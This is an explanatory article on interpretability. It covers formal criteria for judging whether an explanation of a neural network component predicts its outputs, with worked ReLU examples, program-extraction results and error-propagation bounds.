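# Formal criteria for understanding a neural network component by predicting its outputs

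## What does it mean to understand a component by predicting its output?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small calculations. The network learns the numbers used in these calculations from data instead of getting them from a programmer, so nobody knows in advance what any one calculation is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Researchers often report their findings as short explanations of one part of a network, such as "this neuron responds to pictures of dogs" or "this neuron adds two numbers". Because these explanations are easy to write but hard to judge, they need a test. One way to test an explanation is to see how well a person or program can use it to predict the part's output on a given input without running the part. More accurate predictions make a stronger case for the explanation.

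There is no standard definition of understanding a component by predicting its output, and what counts as a good prediction varies. A prediction might need to match the output exactly, match it to within some error, fall on the correct side of a threshold, or match only the average output over many inputs. These standards come from three lines of work. In network verification, computer scientists prove properties of networks. In neuron-explanation research, they produce and score descriptions of single neurons. In work on mechanistic estimates, they try to deduce a network's average output or accuracy from its weights and structure instead of inferring it from sample runs.

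### Components and activations

A component is any part of a network that one can treat as a function from its inputs to an output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "model components" about as broadly, for features, neurons, attention heads, circuits and the connections between them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a narrower term, "unit", for any function of the network's inputs whose output is a single number. This includes neurons, weighted combinations of neurons and the learned features that researchers extract from a layer with an auxiliary network, but excludes attention heads, which output a list of numbers. The restriction is practical because one can compare a predicted number with the true one by subtraction, whereas comparing lists requires first choosing a measure of distance.

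The simplest component is a neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, the weight, and adds up the products together with one more fixed number, the bias. The resulting sum is the pre-activation. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and the result is its activation, which is the neuron's output. A common choice of nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

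ReLU(z) = z if z ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two ReLU neurons share the inputs x1 and x2. Their pre-activations are −2·x1 + x2 + 1 and x1 + 2·x2 + 1. On the input (1, 0), the pre-activations are −1 and 2, so the first neuron is inactive and outputs 0, while the second outputs 2. On (0, 1), both are active and output 2 and 3. While a ReLU neuron is inactive, small changes to its inputs don't change its output. Much of the difficulty in predicting such neurons comes from the kink at zero, where they become active.

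A neuron deep inside a network takes its inputs from earlier neurons, so we can describe it either as a function of the previous layer's outputs or as a function of the image or text that entered the network. "Adds its two inputs" is an explanation of the first kind, and "responds to dogs" is one of the second. We can test either kind by using it to predict the neuron's output.

Such a test does not show that the component was worth singling out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers, and that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Such a neuron still has a definite output for every input, and someone may predict it well with a long and untidy explanation.

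### From an explanation to a predictor

Take a ReLU neuron with two inputs, x1 and x2, which vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The component is

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + 0.98·x2 − 0.5).

Someone looks at the weights, 1 and 0.98, and reports that this neuron adds its two inputs. As it stands the report is hardly testable. Taken literally it means x1 + x2, which is 0.3 on the input (0.2, 0.1), where the neuron in fact outputs 0. A more charitable reading supplies the bias and the ReLU and rounds only the second weight:

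g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5).

The function g is a predictor, which is an explanation that gives a predicted output for every input. To write g down, the explainer has to specify what the English sentence left open, and anyone can then compare g with f.

| x1 | x2 | component f | predictor g | difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 0.02 |
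| 0.1 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The predictor g matches the neuron exactly on the top row and is a little high on the next two. The error on the bottom row is tiny but of a different kind, because g predicts a faint activation where the neuron is inactive. We can't tell from these numbers whether the neuron is an adder until we state what kind of agreement we require.

Predictors in published work are sometimes formulas like this one. *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of very small trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes a network with 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence of ten. According to the researchers' analysis, the activation of one of its neurons is approximately the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one, or zero if that number is negative. This description fully specifies g, so a reader can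 use it to predict the neuron's activation.

Most explanations are in words, which must be converted into numbers before they can be compared with a neuron's activations. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats a concept such as "cat" as a function c(x), the probability that the concept is present in the image x, and measures how similar c is to the neuron's function f. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a procedure for language models in which a simulator receives the explanation and predicts the neuron's activation on each text in a held-out set. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. In both cases the explanation indicates which inputs should activate the neuron more or less, but little about the size of the activation, since the word "cat" doesn't imply an activation of 1.38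 rather than 13.8. Correlation suits such explanations because it doesn't depend on scale, but for the same reason a high correlation doesn't establish that any single predicted value is close to the true one.

### Five choices behind a prediction claim

The claim that g predicts f becomes definite once we specify the domain, how finely g must predict the output, how much error is allowed, whether the claim covers every input or only most of them, and who or what makes the prediction.

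The domain is the set of inputs that the claim covers. In the running example, it is the square in which x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1. Outside the square, the same explanation can do much worse. On the input (0, 100), the neuron outputs 97.5 and g gives 99.5. Verification researchers usually state the domain as a lower and an upper bound on each input. Nobody can write down bounds that pick out realistic photographs or English text, so researchers use a dataset to represent the domain, and the choice of dataset can change the result. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which human annotators working from different datasets assigned very different meanings to the same directions in the activations of the language model BERT.

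Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, show with an invented example how this can happen. Suppose that in the training data of a translation model every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that tracks one of the two properties also tracks the other. "Doctor" and "male" then predict its activation equally well on that data, although only one of them would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Inputs from outside the data are needed to tell the two apart. (A claim about averages or error rates also requires an input distribution, the probabilities with which inputs occur. In the running example this is the uniform distribution on the square.)

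We must also decide how much of the output g has to get right. It might have to predict the neuron's activation value, or only whether the neuron is strongly active. In their simulations, Yan and colleagues set the top 5% of activations to 1 and the rest to 0 before making any comparisons. A coarse prediction like this can be enough for some purposes. Eleftheriadis and colleagues consider two classifiers that give the scores (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) to three possible answers. The scores differ but rank the answers in the same order, so a user who sees only the winning answer would see no difference.

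We must also choose the allowed error, usually written ε. With ε = 0.015, g fails on the third row of the table and passes on the other three. No theorem determines the right ε, so it has to be chosen based on how someone intends to use the prediction. An error of 0.02 is small compared with activations that reach 1.48, but it would be serious if a later layer multiplied it by a thousand.

Verification and neuron-explanation research differ most in which inputs their claims must cover. A verification claim must hold for every input in the domain, so one counterexample refutes it. Neuron explanations typically get a summary score over a dataset, so an explanation can score well while failing badly on a few rare inputs. In the running example, cases like the bottom row of the table all lie in a thin strip of the square, where a claim about every input must hold but a claim about most inputs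 need not. Checking every input by brute force takes a lot of computation. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, point out that the number of cases grows exponentially with the size of the input. A ten-by-ten grid of black or white pixels has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30.

Last, someone or something must make the predictions. Oikarinen and colleagues find that human raters, machine-learning models and existing labels are all in use. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much more often people correctly predict a model's behaviour on new inputs when they have the explanation than when they do not. The comparison is needed because people can often guess a good deal without the explanation. An algorithm does not have a person's limits of memory and patience, so it can succeed with a predictor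 that no human could follow. At the extreme, it can run the component itself and predict every output perfectly.

### Four criteria

The choice of how finely to predict the output gives the criteria their names:

1. Exact prediction: g(x) = f(x) for every input x in the domain.
2. Approximate prediction: g(x) lies within a stated error ε of f(x), either for every input (the worst case) or on average.
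3. Threshold prediction: g gives correctly whether f(x) is above or below a fixed value τ.
4. Average prediction: the explanation yields a correct value, or one within a stated error, for the mean of f over the input distribution.

Exact and approximate prediction have close counterparts in verification. Eleftheriadis and colleagues call two networks strictly equivalent if their outputs agree on every input, and approximately equivalent if the distance between their outputs is always below ε. These definitions are useful, for example, when an engineer wants to replace a large network with a smaller one. They become criteria for understanding if we compare a component with an explanation of it instead of comparing two networks. Threshold prediction is the usual form in neuron-explanation research, where many scoring methods first divide activations into high and low.

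Unlike the other criteria, the average criterion doesn't involve predicting the output on any particular input. ARC holds that an explanation of a trained model amounts to a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the average error that training is meant to reduce. Someone could produce such an estimate and still be unable to say what the model will do next. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on the same small networks, Hilton (2026) therefore presents estimating loss without samples as a practical intermediate target on the way to complete understanding.

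### Where the idea comes from

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) gives an early statement of this idea, called "simulatability". To fully understand a model in this sense, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. The standard therefore requires a person to predict the output of a whole model exactly. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but says the limits of human thought keep the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude. A linear model with enough terms fails this standard, and a compact neural network may do better.

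Lipton's simulatability requires a person to work through the model's own calculations, whereas under the criteria above a predictor g may use any method to predict the output, and is usually of interest because its method is shorter. Lipton discusses parts of models separately, under "decomposability", which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation but includes no test of whether the explanation predicts anything.

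Later definitions give prediction a central role. Barbiero and colleagues trace through several papers the informal idea that a method is interpretable if a user can predict its results, and they formalise it. In their version, the user has a mental model of the system. Running the system and translating its output into the user's terms must give the same result, on every input, as translating the input and running the mental model on it. They conclude that the ability to predict is necessary for interpretability but not sufficient. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Under this definition, prediction is one of several tests of understanding.

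Researchers have agreed on no more than this. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 ways of scoring neuron explanations, drawing on 19 earlier studies, and reported that researchers had not settled on one. Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still list the lack of standardised evaluation as one of the field's persistent problems. Two papers can therefore both claim to have explained a neuron, one by bounding the error on every input in a small box and the other by finding a good correlation on a sample of web text, even though neither result implies the other.

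## What does exact prediction guarantee?

Exact prediction is the strictest of the four criteria. It requires that f(x) = g(x) for every x in the domain D, which amounts to the strict equivalence of Eleftheriadis and colleagues. The adder explanation, g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5), fails this test on the unit square because it rounds the neuron's second weight up to 1, but it is exact on part of the square. In the triangle where x1 + x2 is at most 0.5, which covers one eighth of the square, both pre-activations are zero or negative, so both functions output 0. The explanation is also exact along the bottom edge, where x2 = 0 and the second weight has no effect.

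### What follows from exact agreement

If g is exact, it can replace f inside a network. The later layers then receive the same numbers as before and compute the same results. Even if they multiply the component's output by a thousand, there is no error to multiply. The only condition is that D must contain every value that the earlier layers can send to the component. For example, an explanation that holds only for inputs between 0 and 1 doesn't justify replacing a neuron that sometimes receives an input of 7.

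Anything proved about g's outputs on D is also true of f, for example that they never exceed 1.5 or that they never fall when x1 rises. This is useful because g is usually simpler than f and so easier to prove things about. But only properties of the inputs and outputs carry over, so f may take three thousand steps even if g takes three.

Exact equivalence is also transitive, meaning that if f equals g on D and g equals h on D, then f equals h on D. A researcher can therefore go from a network to a simplified network, then to a table, then to a program, and check each step separately. Approximate equivalence may not be transitive, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues point out. Two errors that are each within ε can add up to an error larger than ε.

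Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried such a chain on circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections. These circuits were too hard to analyse directly, so Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate each one and looked for a short program that matched the imitation. A solver, which is software that either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists, then compared the program with the imitation. For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved that the two agree throughout a bounded domain. For a circuit that tracks quotation marks, the program had matched every example used to select it, but the solver found a three-symbol input on which the program output a double quotation mark while the circuit and its imitation both output a single one. The solver's proof applies to the original circuit only if the imitation also matches the circuit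 on the whole domain.

### What exact agreement leaves open

Exact agreement on D implies nothing about inputs outside D. For example, Somani studied how a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, chooses the right closing quotation mark or bracket. Somani searched for small circuits that did this correctly on a set of development prompts, then tested each selected circuit once on new prompts. A bracket circuit that was right on all its development prompts got 247 of 256 new ones right. With more development prompts, the next bracket circuit got 255 of 256. In the last round, a quotation-mark circuit got 511 of 512. The bracket circuit got all 512, but it had grown to include all 144 of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text.

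Nor does exact agreement show that f computes its output in the way g does, a problem that a later section takes up.

The word "exact" also needs a qualification, because computers round numbers. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit, so two formulas that are equal on paper can give different results on a machine. Somani found such a difference after absorbing the larger model's normalisation layers, which rescale activations, into the neighbouring weights. The two versions of the model were algebraically the same, but their outputs differed substantially in a 16-bit number format. When Somani redid the conversion in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the versions in 32-bit, the largest difference between output scores fell to 0.0000658.

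A claim of exactness should therefore specify the arithmetic. Somani's proofs are about a version of the circuit that uses exact fractions, and ordinary tests connect that version to the running code. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At fixed precision, such a network has finitely many hidden states, so it is already a finite state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states according to the symbols it reads. But the paper's proofs are about smaller machines extracted from the networks, and apply to the networks themselves only under extra conditions.

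### Trying every input

The most direct way to establish exactness is to run f and g on every input in the domain. Somani did this for a network of about 8,000 parameters trained on small versions of the quotation-mark and bracket tasks. Each task had just 128 possible inputs, and the circuits gave the right answer on all of them.

For the GPT-2-sized model, Somani fixed a domain of 1,280 quotation-mark prompts. Because the search for a small exact circuit had failed, Somani made one, reasoning that "we must build the object we can verify." Somani replaced the part of an attention head that determines which positions it attends to with a short program, then further trained only the weights that carry the program's results. The finished circuit has three connections and chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts. This result is exact for the modified model, but it doesn't show that the original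 model worked this way. It also covers only which of two marks gets the higher score, so a later layer that used the scores themselves would need a stronger guarantee.

Because computers round numbers, every numerical domain is finite, but it is seldom small enough to test every input. Two 32-bit inputs have 2^64 possible combinations, or about 18 billion billion. When there are too many inputs to test, showing that predictions are exact requires an argument about the weights.

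### Rescaling and merging neurons

Some changes to a network's weights provably leave its outputs unchanged. For any positive number c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c doesn't change the network's outputs. With c = 2, the neuron in the running example becomes ReLU(2·x1 + 1.96·x2 − 1), and its outgoing weights are halved. Every neuron can therefore be rescaled to a standard form, for instance by scaling its largest incoming weight to 1 or −1. Neurons that looked different may then turn out to be copies of each other.

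Two neurons can be merged if they always output the same value as each other, even if they are not copies. Suppose neurons a and b always match, and call their shared output v. In the next layer, neuron c gives them weights 3 and 1, and neuron d gives them weights 2 and 2, so both receive a total of 4v. If c and d have the same bias and activation function and no other inputs, they always match too, even though their weights differ.

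*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) turns this reasoning into a general method. A bisimulation sorts each layer's neurons into groups. Two neurons may share a group only if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. The method replaces each group with a single neuron whose incoming weights are those totals. Prabhakar proves, layer by layer, that the merged network has the same outputs as the original, and gives an algorithm that finds the smallest network this merging can produce.

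That network isn't necessarily the smallest equivalent one. For example, the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x) fail the test because their incoming weights differ, but they can merge once rescaling makes them identical. More seriously, training rarely produces weights that match exactly. Prabhakar acknowledges that exact merging can shrink networks only by a limited amount, and also develops an approximate version.

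### Turning a recurrent network into code

A program can be much easier to read than a merged network, and one can be extracted fairly directly from a recurrent network. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simple procedure, which runs the network on many sequences and treats each distinct hidden state as a state of a machine. A table records each state's output and which state follows it for each possible next symbol. If two sequences lead to exactly the same hidden state, their hidden states will remain identical whenever the same symbols follow, because the network's next step depends only on its hidden state and the next symbol. So if every transition leads to a state already in the table, the table is exact for sequences of any length.

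In practice the hidden states form tight clusters rather than coinciding exactly. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a four-stage automatic method that handles these clusters and then writes Python code.

1. **Training.** MIPS looks for the smallest recurrent network that learns the task, starting with tiny ones and increasing the size until a network scores 100% on a batch of 65,536 test samples.
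2. **Simplification.** MIPS puts the network into a standard form. If A is an invertible matrix, replacing the hidden state h with Ah and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the outputs unchanged, so MIPS chooses an A that makes the weights simple. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. This rounding, unlike the change of coordinates, can slightly alter what the network computes.
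3. **Finding the states.** MIPS replaces each hidden state with a few bits or whole numbers. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four clusters, which correspond to two bits: the output digit and the carry. In other networks the states lie on a regular grid. Hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The network then becomes a pair of lookup tables, one for the next state and one for the output.
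4. **Writing the code.** MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables and puts them into a Python loop.

For binary addition, the result is the method taught in school. At each position the program adds the two digits and the carry, writes down the last digit of the sum, and carries a 1 if at least two of the three were 1. The simplification stage can make the code much more readable. For a network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS without this stage produced code full of constants such as 472 and 483. With it, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

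Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks involving lists of bits or integers, after discarding any that their networks failed to learn perfectly. MIPS solved 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, solved 30 when given examples of each task and three attempts at writing a program. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The published version of their paper lists which formula-finding method applies to each task, and counting by method shows that most of MIPS's successes were on the simplest kind of task.

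| Method for finding the formula | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean formulas | 15 | 10 |
| General formula search | 27 | 5 |
| None expected to work | 2 | 0 |

Noise caused some of the failures. For the task of subtracting one absolute value from another, the hidden states were nearly on a grid, but a few entries in the lookup table were wrong. No short formula fits a table with errors. Other networks, such as those that find the most frequent number in a list, stored information in continuous quantities, which MIPS is not designed to handle.

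### Was the extracted code exact?

Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program reached 100% accuracy on test examples, not on every input. A program that passed could therefore still be wrong on untested inputs, and the share of inputs left untested depends on the task. A string of ten bits has only 1,024 possible values, so a large random test would almost certainly include them all. But there are 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit strings, so even a test of 65,536 samples would cover at most one in sixteen. For lists of ten integers, each with a hundred possible values, a test that size would cover a negligible fraction.

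They also translated the binary adder program into Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that it correctly adds every pair of ten-bit strings. The proof doesn't show that the network adds correctly, because only tests connect the program to the network. If the network made a mistake on an untested pair, the program would still be a correct adder but would not predict the network exactly.

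The program may also predict only a rounded version of the network's output. The network for the bitwise OR task has no nonlinear step, so it cannot exactly compute OR, which is 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and 1 for the other three pairs. Its best possible outputs are 0.25 for (0, 0), 0.75 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 1.25 for (1, 1). Michaud and colleagues report a test loss of 0.0303, which is what an error of 0.25 on every input would give. The extracted program's outputs are 0 or 1, so they never equal the network's raw output, but they always match that output rounded to the nearest whole number. Whether this counts as exact prediction depends on whether the component includes the rounding.

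### Programs from transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which use attention heads and don't carry a single hidden state from step to step. In 2026, two groups published methods for extracting programs from small transformers, and their results suggest that short programs tend to be less exact.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) proves that a GPT-2-style transformer can be translated into a program with exactly the same outputs, as long as its normalisation layers act as linear operations. But the program can be very long, because it needs a separate variable for each path information can take through the network, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. For finding the most frequent character in a string, the program for a one-layer transformer with four attention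 heads had 56 lines, while the program for a four-layer transformer with four heads per layer had 16,201,616.

Huang and colleagues then removed every part of the program that seemed to make little difference. Each version shrank to three lines that count the characters and choose the most common one. These short programs no longer have the guarantee. They were accepted if, on at least 90% of random test inputs, their top prediction matched the network's at every scored position. Huang and colleagues found such programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which the transformers also worked for inputs longer than those in training, and for none of the three on which the transformers failed for longer inputs.

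Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, changed the network instead. In their Discrete Transformer, training gradually forces each attention head to copy a single value from one position, and each small block of neurons typically has just two inputs. A formula search can then work on one block at a time. The method did about as well as MIPS on the tasks they share, and it can also handle continuous quantities, which MIPS can't. But Zhang and colleagues fit the formulas to recorded inputs and outputs and describe the finished programs as close approximations to the network, so this method doesn't provide a proof either.

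Work on ordinary language models has so far aimed for approximation. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) uses a language model to write Python programs that imitate attention heads in models of up to about three billion parameters. Many of the programs are accurate, but none has to match its head exactly.

### Must an exact explanation account for noise?

*Dmitry's Koan*, a blog post by an interpretability researcher, questions whether exactness is a sensible goal. A trained network's weights depend on errors in the data, which examples were in the training set, and random choices made during training. The network may also be unable to represent the ideal function. For instance, a ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, so it can't exactly match a smooth curve. An exact explanation would have to reproduce all the resulting irregularities. In the running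 example, "this neuron adds its inputs" may capture everything useful about the neuron, and the difference between 0.98 and 1 may be an accident of training. Yet this explanation fails the exact criterion, while a bare copy of the weights meets it.

Memorisation makes the problem worse. Networks often have spare parameters, and the post cites evidence that they can use them to memorise individual training examples. An exact explanation of a language model would have to include every memorised example, even a quotation from obscure fan fiction that appears a few dozen times online. The researcher concludes that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision" and recommends stating that scale. One way to explore this scale is to sample networks with nearby weights and a somewhat higher loss. These networks should tend to lose memorised details but keep more general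 behaviour, so an explanation of the general behaviour should still hold for them.

The best defense of exactness is to choose an output coarse enough that the noise doesn't change it. The OR network is off by 0.25 on every input, but a one-line program predicts its rounded output perfectly. Somani's circuit only has to choose the right quotation mark, and small changes to the underlying numbers don't affect that choice, so a short explanation is exact there too.

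This reply doesn't work for memorised exceptions, because they can also change the rounded output. An exact explanation must either list them or leave those inputs out of its domain. An approximate explanation that omits the exceptions is better for someone who wants to know the general method a network uses. But someone who plans to replace the component, or to prove that it never produces a certain output, needs to know about the exceptions, because they affect what the network does even if they are accidents of training.

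## What does approximate prediction guarantee?

Approximate prediction allows an error of up to ε, either on every input in the domain D or on average. The worst-case form is therefore

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D.

The average form limits the typical error over an input distribution. Its usual measure is the root-mean-square error, or RMS error:

RMS error = √E[(f(x) − g(x))²],

where E means the average over the input distribution. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling, and it gives large errors extra weight.

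For the adder explanation, f and g differ by 0.02·x2 where both are active, because of the rounded weight. This difference is largest along the top edge of the square, where x2 = 1, so the worst-case error is 0.02. If both functions were active everywhere, the RMS error would be 0.02/√3, since the average of x2² between 0 and 1 is one third. The RMS error is slightly lower, about 0.0115, because there is no error in the corner where both functions output 0.

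An RMS error can't exceed the worst-case error on the same domain, so a worst-case bound of 0.02 guarantees an RMS error of at most 0.02 under every input distribution on the square. But an RMS error of 0.02 doesn't guarantee any particular worst-case bound.

When a component outputs a list of numbers, we also need a rule for measuring the distance between two outputs, and the choice of rule can decide whether a prediction passes. Eleftheriadis and colleagues define approximate equivalence for three such rules. In their example, two classifiers output the scores (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15). The absolute differences add up to 0.2, the straight-line distance is about 0.12, and the largest single difference is 0.1. With ε = 0.15, the outputs are too far apart under the first rule but close enough under the other two.

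### What a worst-case bound supports

If g is always within ε of f, then f(x) lies between g(x) − ε and g(x) + ε. Any upper or lower bound on g therefore gives a bound on f that is looser by ε. For example, the adder explanation never exceeds 1.5 on the unit square, so the neuron never exceeds 1.52 there. The neuron's true maximum is 1.48. If g is more than 2ε higher on one input than on another, f is also higher on that input. If g is more than ε away from a threshold, f is on the same side of the threshold as g.

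Even if a predictor's outputs are always close to the component's, their slopes can be very different. Suppose a component computes x1 + 0.02·sin(1000·x1) and we predict that it outputs x1. The prediction is never off by more than 0.02, but the component's slope varies between −19 and 21, while the predictor's slope is always 1. Using the predictor to estimate how the component responds to a tiny change in its input would usually give the wrong size, and often the wrong direction.

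Errors also add up when explanations form a chain. If g is within ε₁ of f, and h is within ε₂ of g, then

|f(x) − h(x)| ≤ |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − h(x)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

Suppose someone simplifies the adder explanation g further by rounding its bias, and gets h(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.48). The functions g and h never differ by more than 0.02, but at (1, 1) the neuron f outputs 1.48 and h outputs 1.52, a difference of 0.04. Matching within a tolerance of 0.02 is therefore not transitive, since f matches g and g matches h, but f doesn't match h. After fifty simplifications, each within 0.02 of the one before, the final version is only guaranteed to be within 1 of the neuron, about two thirds of the neuron's range. RMS errors add in the same way if every step uses the same input distribution.

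### What an average error supports

An RMS error limits how common large errors can be. Suppose the error is at least t on a fraction p of inputs. Those inputs alone contribute at least p·t² to the average squared error, so

p ≤ (RMS error / t)².

If the RMS error is 0.01, errors of 0.1 or more can occur on at most 1% of inputs. If the mean absolute error is 0.01, they can occur on up to 10% of inputs, so it matters which average a paper reports.

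The limit is often loose. For the adder explanation, it allows errors of 0.02 on a third of the square, but errors that large occur only along the top edge. Still, the limit can't be tightened without more information, because some predictors reach it. A predictor that is perfect on 99% of inputs and off by 0.1 on the rest has an RMS error of exactly 0.01. So does one that is off by 1 on one input in ten thousand, or by 100 on one in a hundred million, and perfect on the rest.

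The average error also doesn't show which inputs have the large errors. They could be scattered at random or all be requests for help with a crime. This becomes a problem when the input distribution changes. If no input becomes more than c times as likely as before, the average squared error grows by a factor of at most c, and the RMS error by at most √c. An RMS error of 0.01 could become 0.1 if some inputs become a hundred times as common. The old average puts no limit on the error for inputs that never occurred under the old distribution.

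### Variance explained and correlation

An RMS error of 0.01 is small for a neuron whose activations reach 1.48 and useless for one whose activations never exceed 0.005. To allow for this, researchers often compare the squared error with the component's variance:

variance explained = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f).

Var(f) is the average squared error of always guessing f's mean. A predictor that explains 0% of the variance is therefore no better than guessing the mean, and one with a negative score is worse. The neuron in the running example has a variance of about 0.137 (a standard deviation of 0.37), and the adder explanation accounts for 99.9% of the variance.

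An explanation's RMS error, in the component's own units, is the component's standard deviation times the square root of the unexplained fraction of variance. If an explanation accounts for 99% of the variance, its RMS error is a tenth of the standard deviation, which is 0.037 for this neuron and 5 for a component with a standard deviation of 50. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper gives only the percentage.

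Correlation discards more information. It measures how closely f and g follow a straight-line relationship, whatever the line:

r = Cov(f, g) / (SD(f) · SD(g)).

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive when f and g tend to be high on the same inputs, and SD is the standard deviation. Doubling g or adding a constant to it leaves r unchanged. The four predictors below, all for the same neuron, show how much the measures can disagree.

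| Predictor | Worst-case error | RMS error | Variance explained | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.02 | 0.0115 | 99.90% | 0.9999 |
| g + 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 30% | 0.9999 |
| 2·g | 1.52 | 0.65 | −211% | 0.9999 |
| f itself, but 1 too low when both inputs exceed 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 99.93% | 0.9996 |

The predictor 2·g has a nearly perfect correlation but is much worse than a constant guess. The predictor 1,000·g would have the same correlation, with errors of almost 1,500.

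A high correlation guarantees less accuracy than it seems to, even after the predictor is rescaled and shifted to minimize its error. A predictor with correlation r then explains r² of the variance, so its RMS error is √(1 − r²) times the component's standard deviation. That is about 14% of the standard deviation for a correlation of 0.99, and 44% for a correlation of 0.9.

The predictor in the bottom row of the table has a lower RMS error than g and explains more variance, but its worst error is fifty times g's. All the averages are barely affected by its errors because they are confined to one ten-thousandth of the square.

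### How errors grow through a network

A component's output is usually an input to something else. Suppose a network is a chain of k stages, and we replace every stage with a predictor. The first predictor passes on a slightly wrong value, and the second adds its own error to what the original second stage would have output given that value.

Let L be the most that a stage can stretch a difference between two inputs. With L = 2, for example, inputs that differ by 0.01 can lead to outputs that differ by up to 0.02. The neuron in the running example has a stretch factor of 1.98, because if both of its inputs are too high by 0.01, its pre-activation is too high by 0.0198. Now let y be the value that a stage f receives in the original network, and y′ the slightly wrong value that its predictor g receives. Then

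|g(y′) − f(y)| ≤ |g(y′) − f(y′)| + |f(y′) − f(y)| ≤ ε + L·|y′ − y|.

The total error after each stage is at most L times the error that came in, plus ε. It starts at ε, then becomes ε(1 + L), then ε(1 + L + L²), and after k stages it is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

With L = 2 and k = 10, the sum is 1,023. If each predictor is within 0.02 of its stage's output, the predictors together could still be off by more than 20. The table gives the sum for other values.

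| Stretch factor L | 5 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 31 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |

Whether L is above or below 1 matters more than the size of ε. When L is below 1, each stage shrinks the errors it receives and the total stays bounded however long the chain gets, but when L is above 1, the total can grow exponentially. Some chains reach the bound. For example, if every stage doubles its input and every predictor doubles it and adds ε, the error after ten stages is exactly 1,023ε. In most networks, the errors will partly cancel, and few of them will point in the direction that the next stage stretches most.

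Engineers face the same calculation when a neural network controls a machine, because the controller's output changes the machine's state and the state is the controller's next input. Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, argue that a bound on the difference between two controllers given the same input isn't enough here, since after one step the two no longer have the same input. They use a definition with two numbers. Controllers K₁ and K₂ are (L, ε)-conformant if, for all inputs x₁ and x₂,

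‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L·‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε,

where the double bars stand for the size of a list of numbers, in their case the sum of absolute values. For machines that respond linearly, they prove that the gap between the two systems grows at most like the sum above.

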